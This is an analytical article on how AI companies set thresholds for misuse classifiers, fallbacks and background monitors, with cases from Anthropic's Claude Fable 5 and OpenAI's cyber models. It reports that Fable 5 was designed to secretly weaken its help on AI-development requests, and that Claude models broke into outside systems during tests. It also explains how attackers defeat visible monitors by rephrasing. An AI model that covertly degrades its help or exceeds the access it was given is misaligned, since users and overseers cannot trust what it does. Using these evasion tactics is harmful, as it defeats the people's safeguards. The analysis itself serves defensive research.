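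Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 Tesla users about when and why they or the car switched the assistance off. Some said they had stopped using it for a time because of sudden braking. They feared that cars behind might hit them, and associated the braking with Tesla's change from using radar and cameras to cameras alone. The interviews can't show how common this reaction is, because the researchers recruited enthusiasts through online forums. But enthusiasts are probably unusually patient with the technology, and even some of them gave up on it temporarily.

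Safety calculations can miss the harm caused by false alarms. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) works through a deliberately simple example with a target of less than one collision per 100,000 km. A car meets the target if it encounters fewer than one stationary object per 100 km and fails to brake in time for fewer than one in 1,000 of them. The model contains no other traffic, so unnecessary braking can make the car "functionally useless, but never unsafe". A designer who used this result on a real road could set the braking threshold so low that the car brakes constantly and still passes the calculation. Including the risk of being hit from behind and the drivers who switch the system off would limit how low the threshold can go.

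## How do AI companies set the trade-off for language models?

Companies that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, have a milder fallback than braking. A classifier screens each request to the strongest model, and if it detects signs of a dangerous purpose, a weaker model answers instead. Here the classifier is the monitor, and the language model is the system it monitors. After a false alarm, the user usually still gets an answer, but of somewhat lower quality.

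Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 20 of a user's questions and the company sends them to a weaker model, which answers 17 of them just as well. The user gets three worse answers. If the company refused flagged questions instead, the user would get no answer to any of the 20. The company can therefore tolerate more false alarms. But using a weaker model protects only against harmful help that the stronger model can give and the weaker one can't.

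### Biology at the launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch post describes classifiers for three kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Selected organisations got the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted.

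The biology safeguard was by far the broadest. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users.

Its main reason was that misuse could be catastrophic. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. It did better than specialised models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Harmful requests are also hard to recognise. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and an attacker can present a dangerous task as ordinary research. The bell curves of scores for harmful and harmless requests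 therefore overlap heavily, so a threshold that catches nearly all the harmful requests also catches many harmless ones.

The cost-ratio rule implies that a company that blocks a request with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm treats a miss as about 100,000 times as bad as a needless fallback. That ratio is easy to defend if the miss could contribute to a biological weapon and the fallback gives a slightly worse explanation of photosynthesis. Anthropic doesn't state a ratio in its posts, so it is unclear how much it relied on one to set its threshold.

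Anthropic's other reason for using the broad classifier was that a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months, during which nobody could have used the model. With the broad classifier, fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average, which reduced availability for users as a whole much less than a delay would have.

However, the 5% average doesn't show how fallbacks were distributed among users. If 2% of sessions belonged to biologists and nearly all of those included a fallback, biologists would account for nearly 2 of the 5 percentage points, and for them it would be almost as if the model had not been released. The 5% is also not a false-alarm rate, because it includes correct alarms and counts sessions, each of which may contain many requests.

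### The safety margin and the August update

Anthropic's August post uses a diagram to explain how broad the block is. It orders biology requests by risk. Clearly harmful requests come first, followed by dual-use requests, which could serve good or bad purposes. Next is what Anthropic calls a safety margin, which contains requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier still blocks. Clearly harmless requests come last. At launch, the blocking boundary was far towards the harmless end.

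Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed requests from blocked ones, and described harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks, in which a request goes to a weaker model, by about 85% across its products. Users can now ask about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, and the weaker model for biology is now Claude Opus 5.

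If the new classifier still stops everything Anthropic wants stopped, at least 85% of the old fallbacks in the test were false alarms by the company's own definition. Such a large share is unsurprising because very few people who ask about biology want to build a weapon.

Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier blocks content outside the scope of its rules. A virologist's legitimate question falls inside that scope, so blocking it does not count as a false positive, even if the answer would have been safe. A company could therefore reduce its reported false positives just by widening the scope. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

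The 85% figure also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a better score and how much from a higher threshold, which would let more harmful requests through. Anthropic says the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. It also says it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. But it gives no miss rate from before or after the change, so readers can't separate the two effects.

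### What the fallbacks cost users

Complaints began almost immediately, and The News International covered the refusals the day after the launch in *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the excessive blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task after harmless requests.

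Such interruptions may happen partly because the classifiers read so much text. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they check files, web search results and the model's stored memories as well as the user's messages. A programmer can therefore set off an alarm with text that somebody else wrote, and a task that involves reading many documents gives the classifiers many chances to raise a false alarm.

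After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Developers who build their own software on Fable 5 have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request gets no answer.

Fallbacks complicated independent tests of Fable 5 because testers had to decide whether to measure the model alone or together with its fallback, as customers would use it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks in roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of less than 5%, which is a share of ordinary sessions rather than test tasks.

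The clearest measurement of lost quality comes from the next version. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Any systematic difference in their scores should therefore come from the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points to a gap of 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks. False alarms can thus reduce quality even for a programmer who never needs help with biology.

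paddo also reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack was on the fallback model. Such a success may be less dangerous because the weaker model has less to offer, but it is a reminder that the fallback needs safeguards too.

Cybersecurity now appears to be the harder area. On its help page, Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates there, and it lists biology, distillation and the development of advanced AI as the categories with the lowest false-positive rates in September 2026. In those three categories, the company charges for requests it blocks before any output, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. Users may therefore have to pay for requests that were blocked by mistake.

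### Hidden safeguards and visible ones

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against requests aimed at developing advanced language models. According to its system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, the model would recognise such requests and make its help less effective without telling the user. AI researchers objected strongly. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic reversed the policy two days after the launch, apologised, and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

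Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what sets it off, so it has to withstand probing. A hidden safeguard, it said, could be aimed more narrowly, which allowed a quick release with very few false positives.

An attacker can probe a monitor by rewording a harmful request. If the monitor misses 10% of harmful requests and the attacker tries 20 versions, at least one gets through 88% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. The attacker can tell which one if fallbacks are visible, but if they are hidden, the attacker has to pick out about two good answers from among 18 weakened ones.

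To give the attacker only a 10% chance of success over 20 visible attempts, the designer would have to reduce the miss rate for each attempt from 10% to about 0.5%. With the bell curves from the traffic sign example, the false-alarm rate would then rise from 5% to about 36%. The actual increase may be smaller, because real attempts are not independent and a company can suspend an account long before the twentieth attempt.

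The case against hiding the safeguard is that each false alarm does more damage. A user who receives a deliberately weakened answer will take it for the model's best effort, so they won't know to rephrase the request, try another model or complain. A researcher may build an experiment on the bad advice. The company also loses the complaints that would help it find its false alarms. Anthropic's users had no way to confirm whether its hidden safeguard had very few false positives.

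Willison welcomed the change but argued that Anthropic should drop this category of restriction altogether. The company has kept it for a narrow set of tasks, such as building infrastructure to train a model across many computers. Anthropic says false positives in this category are now among the least frequent, so making the safeguard visible did not necessarily lead to a large number of them. But its help page gives no figures, so we can't compare the rates before and after the change.

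### OpenAI's checks on requests and accounts

OpenAI faced a similar decision in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning it could remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests, which the company considers necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but applied the stricter safeguards because it could not rule this out.

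This caution comes at an earlier stage than the alarm threshold. If the model was less dangerous than its rating implied, the safeguards would have inconvenienced its users to prevent attacks that it could not have helped with much.

OpenAI rerouted suspected cyber requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to a less capable model and introduced a programme for people with a legitimate need. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from someone who wants to repair the code or to attack it. The text of the request is the same in both cases, so a better text classifier would not help much, and the programme instead bases access on identity and trust. OpenAI admitted that its monitors might affect legitimate security work while it calibrated them.

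The base rate of malicious requests depends on who is asking. Suppose 1% of such requests from unknown users are malicious, compared with 0.01% of those from verified professionals. If a monitor catches 90% of malicious requests and flags 5% of harmless ones, about 15% of its alarms on unknown users are correct, compared with about 0.18% of its alarms on professionals. It therefore makes sense to relax the threshold for verified users, as long as attackers can't easily steal or fake their accounts. Anthropic also has access programmes of this kind for cybersecurity and biology.

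OpenAI's later safeguards rely more on delaying answers and on an account's history. For some versions of GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs an additional check on suspicious requests before it shows the rest of the answer. The user can wait or retry with a faster, less capable model, but the company says this control will not switch models without telling the user. If an account sends many requests that look risky, the additional checks may temporarily apply to all its requests to those versions, so a security researcher may also wait longer for answers that have nothing to do with cybersecurity or biology.

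The rules for outside developers are stricter. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, the developer's organisation may lose access to these models. An organisation that gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each user can limit the suspension to the user concerned, after warnings and a human review.

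| Product | What happens after an alarm | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps | A weaker model answers, with a notice | Some quality |
| Fable 5 in other developers' software, no fallback set up | The request gets no answer | The answer |
| GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's coding tool | A further check, then the answer or a block | Time, or the answer if the check also errs |
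| OpenAI's cyber models in other developers' software | Temporary loss of access after repeated signs | Up to seven days' use, unless an appeal succeeds |

The last fallback is by far the most expensive, but it usually requires more evidence than a single request provides. The check on GPT-5.6 also saves money because only flagged requests need the slower examination. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a similar arrangement in Claude Opus 5, where a probe reads the model's internal values on every request and passes suspicious requests to a second check.

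Adding a second stage to check what the first one flags reduces false alarms but misses more harmful requests. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless requests and the second confirms a tenth of those, only 0.5% of harmless requests cause a false alarm. But if each stage catches 95% of the harmful requests that reach it, the two together catch only about 90%.

### A 1% false-positive rate at scale

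An alarm can leave the answer unchanged. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a human should look at it and whether Claude refused. The user doesn't see this exchange.

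On Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the system still has its internal representation of the conversation in memory. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at less than 2%, whereas a separate safety model may need nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

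Whether a 1% false-positive rate is low depends on how many conversations there are. Suppose a company handles a million a day, of which 1,000 are potentially harmful. Self-assessment would flag 780 of those and 9,990 harmless ones, so 93% of its flags would be false. At two minutes per conversation, a person would need about 360 hours to review one day's flags.

Anthropic avoids most of this work by grouping the flags. According to 凤凰网, the system sorts them by organisation each night, and accounts with several serious flags in one day go to the safety team. Suppose the team looks at accounts with at least five flags. If false flags were independent, an account with 100 harmless conversations a day would reach that number on about one day in 300. An account with ten harmful conversations would reach it 99% of the time. This comparison is too favourable because false flags may not be independent.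 A novelist who writes about murder may set off the same false alarm in every conversation, just as one confusing traffic sign can affect a whole run of camera frames.

Zhang and colleagues report that the monitor found large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. In one case that 凤凰网 describes, a single customer accounted for more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

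Self-assessment works much less well as a live filter. When Anthropic tried this, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which wording triggered a block and try another. A background monitor gives them no such feedback. Anthropic saw the same advantage in its hidden safeguard for AI development, but a false alarm from a background monitor doesn't make the user's answer worse. It may still reduce the user's privacy, since a member of staff may read the conversation. A background monitor also can't prevent the first harmful answer, which matters greatly if one answer is enough to do damage.

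The 78% is the share of conversations flagged by the stronger classifier that self-assessment also caught, so its share of all misuse may be lower. If the stronger classifier recognises 90% of harmful conversations and self-assessment catches none of the rest, self-assessment catches about 70% of the total. The two probably miss some of the same cases, because Anthropic trained Fable 5's assessments on examples from a stronger model, and Fable 5 may have learned to miss what that model misses. The comparison can also understate self-assessment's accuracy, because a harmful conversation that only self-assessment recognises would count as a false positive.

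Anthropic tested whether the model had only memorised known kinds of misuse. It removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, and detection in the missing category hardly fell. Across four sizes of model, detection at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

A search for serious incidents may find very few. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of 481 million transcripts from testing and training, which the company ran after Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed these, which were too many for any human team to read. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as severe, so the first scan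 flagged 2.3 million transcripts for each one. That scan was deliberately broad, and most of its flags were probably correct about internet access, but they were still false leads for someone looking for break-ins.

### Miss rates that outsiders cannot check

The companies have published more about their false alarms than about their misses. Anthropic's two posts on Fable 5 give no miss rate for the biology classifier, either at launch or after the August update. OpenAI's page on cybersecurity checks gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a miss rate and says only that the company expects the checks to affect a small portion of traffic.

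Without miss rates, outsiders can't tell whether a threshold is sensible. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful biology requests, of which the old classifier would miss 1%. If the new one also misses 1%, the August update removed 85% of the fallbacks without letting more harmful requests through. If the new one misses 5%, 40 more harmful requests reach the stronger model. Anthropic's published figure would be 85% in both cases.

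The published attack tests only partly fill the gap. Before the launch, Anthropic offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards on many different requests. Testers found none in over 1,000 hours. If such discoveries occurred at a constant rate, the rule of 3 would give a 95% upper bound of about one per 330 hours of similar testing. A determined group can spend far more than 330 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief trial.

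Later in June, a jailbreak led the American government to impose export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That means a miss rate below 1%, but only for a method the company knew and had prepared for, and the next attacker will probably use a different one.

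Companies have a reasonable case for some secrecy. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers an earlier set of safeguards, omits details that could help attackers or reveal company secrets. A list of the subjects on which a classifier fails most often would help an attacker, but an overall miss rate would help much less. A company could also show the detailed results to an independent auditor without publishing them.

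A miss rate alone would still not show how much harm gets through. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, call the existing evidence a patchwork that is hard to connect to real decisions. They propose that a developer have testers attack the safeguards to estimate how much effort evasion takes, then use that estimate to model how much the AI system would help people who want to do harm. This suits language models better than the traffic sign arithmetic because an attacker keeps trying until something works.

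Even a correct miss rate covers only the requests that a classifier screens. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked. If a classifier misses 1% of the harmful requests it screens, and another 1% of harmful requests never reach it, the overall miss rate is about 2%, twice what a test would show.
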